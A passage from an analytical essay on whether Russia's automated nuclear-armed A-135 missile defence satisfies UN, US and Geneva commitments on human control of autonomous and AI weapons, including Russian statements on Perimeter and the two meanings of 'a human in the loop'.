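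The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands, in its first operative paragraph, "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology." The word "including" means that the demand also applies to older automatic systems. The A-135 seems to be covered because its computer orders nuclear interceptors to launch, though a Russian diplomat could answer that "nuclear command, control and communications" refers only to the network for offensive weapons. If the demand does cover the A-135, a single order to start combat mode would probably not satisfy it, because a crew whose switches are blocked can hardly exercise oversight.

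In the next paragraph, which covers only AI, the Assembly urges nuclear states to declare that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons." Mennesson and Harjani define AI in this context as systems trained on large datasets rather than ones that follow pre-programmed rules. Judging by its published history, the A-135 does not meet that definition, so a state could comply with the paragraph and still use 1980s software to fire nuclear weapons automatically.

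The resolution is not legally binding, but it put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to the treaty banning nuclear weapons made a similar appeal to the nuclear-armed states (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*). All nine of those states had boycotted the conference.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

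The 25 January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator." This definition is very close to Khodarenok's description of the A-135 in wartime.

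Most such weapons must pass a review by senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts weapons used for local defense of staffed installations against "time-critical or saturation attacks," and those defending crewed vehicles and ships. The exemption, which typically applies to missile defense, covers only attacks too fast or too large for people to handle one target at a time, and the weapon may fire only at objects.

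An American A-135 would probably not qualify for this exception, which applies only to weapons that an operator supervises and can stop before they do unacceptable damage. An operator whose switches are blocked could not do that. Defending a whole capital region is also hard to count as local defense. Senior officials could still approve the weapon after a review, because the directive does not ban autonomous weapons. The 1987 law on strategic defenses would not prevent this either, since it does not cover the interception of warheads in the last part of their flight.

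The exception depends on the type of target and the speed of the attack, not on the size of the interceptor's explosion, a gap that the Moscow case makes visible. This hardly matters for a conventional interceptor, but the separate American rules on presidential authority would have to provide most of the control over the use of a nuclear one.

| Commitment | Date | What has to stay under human control | Would one order to start combat mode be enough? |
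|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French pledge | 29 July 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Only on a loose reading |
| US directive on autonomous weapons | 25 January 2023 | Appropriate judgment over the use of force | Possibly, after senior review |
| US-Chinese statement | 16 November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Probably |
| UN General Assembly resolution | 1 December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications | Probably not, if the crew can't intervene |

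### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing rules. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), they are to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding.

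The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reported that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules. Russia, the United States and Israel were among those opposed. The convention works by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The General Assembly does not require consensus, and 163 states supported its latest resolution on autonomous weapons, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

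Any new rules would probably not cover the A-135, because its interceptors carry nuclear charges and the convention deals with conventional weapons. Its successor might be covered if Russia gives it interceptors that destroy warheads by collision, even though it would be less dangerous without a nuclear charge. The rules might still change little for it, since missile defenses are a natural candidate for an exemption.

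### The Russian position, Karakayev and Perimeter

Su and colleagues conclude that Russia has no clear official position on AI in nuclear command. In the Geneva debate, Russia accepts that people should keep control of weapons but considers it inappropriate for others to define "meaningful" control or prescribe "forms and degrees of human involvement." This would let Russia regard the switch to combat mode as sufficient control over the A-135 without having to describe it to anyone.

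General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, was more specific about offensive missiles. He told *Krasnaya Zvezda* in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical." He said that the technologies for automating even some routine work had not been fully studied, and that weapons of such power needed constant human attention. The word "currently" leaves open whether better technology would change his view.

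Karakayev has also distinguished between automated and automatic delivery of launch orders. As the Soviet glossary defines the terms, people help pass on an automated order, while equipment carries an automatic order to the launchers by itself. Somebody has to give the order in both cases, so fully automatic delivery is compatible with his insistence on a human decision. The distinction concerns how quickly and reliably that decision reaches the missiles.

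Perimeter is the hardest test of this. Karakayev told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* in 2011 that it existed and was on combat duty. Western writers often call it "Dead Hand" and describe a machine that would retaliate after everyone in charge had died. The evidence suggests that it needs a human order, but Russia has published no rules that would settle the matter and probably benefits from some uncertainty. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, alluded to the "Dead Hand" in a public quarrel with Donald Trump.

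Automatic fire by the A-135 leaves one more decision to a computer than even an automatic launch order from Perimeter would. Planners choose the targets of offensive missiles in advance, so Perimeter would only have to deliver the order to launch. The A-135's computer also has to decide which objects in the sky are targets, although a mistake by it would kill far fewer people than a mistake by Perimeter.

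The lack of agreed terms makes all of this harder to discuss. In a survey of Russian writing, Shakirov found no common language for AI and nuclear command, even among Russians, and recommended that the nuclear states compile a shared glossary. It could start by defining "automated" and "automatic".

### Two meanings of "a human in the loop"

A state that promises "a human in the loop" may mean that a person will decide whether to enable the system before any nuclear battle begins, or that a person will decide whether to engage each target. With the A-135, a state could keep the first promise but probably not the second, at least in the late layer, where an operator would have less than two seconds for each object.

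Su and colleagues report that American specialists raise a related objection. They find the phrase misleading because it suggests that someone is in constant contact with a weapon until it hits, and almost no guided missile works like that. The United States has argued at the UN that machines should help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. An enabling decision can meet that standard if the commander understands what the machine will do next.

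Approving each target separately is safer than approving the whole group at once if the main worry is many mistaken launches, but not if it is any mistaken launch at all. Suppose the radar shows ten false targets, and an officer wrongly approves whatever is on the screen 10 percent of the time. With one decision for the whole group, there is a 10 percent chance of ten mistaken launches and a 90 percent chance of none. With ten independent decisions, the average number of mistaken launches is still one, but the chance of at least one rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, and the chance of all ten falls to one in ten billion.

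Separate approval therefore protects well against a mistaken salvo but poorly against a single mistaken explosion. In practice the ten decisions would not be independent, because an officer who believed the first false target would probably believe the others. Hurrying would also raise the error rate, so with only 16 seconds available, one careful decision could easily be better than ten rushed ones. The case for separate approval was stronger for the long-range interceptors, which might have left several minutes to decide.

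Promises about enabling are also easier to check. Inspectors could count warheads in a depot or confirm that a silo held an unarmed missile, much as they have under arms control treaties. A promise that a person will approve each target depends on software and standing orders, and a state could change either quickly without outsiders noticing.
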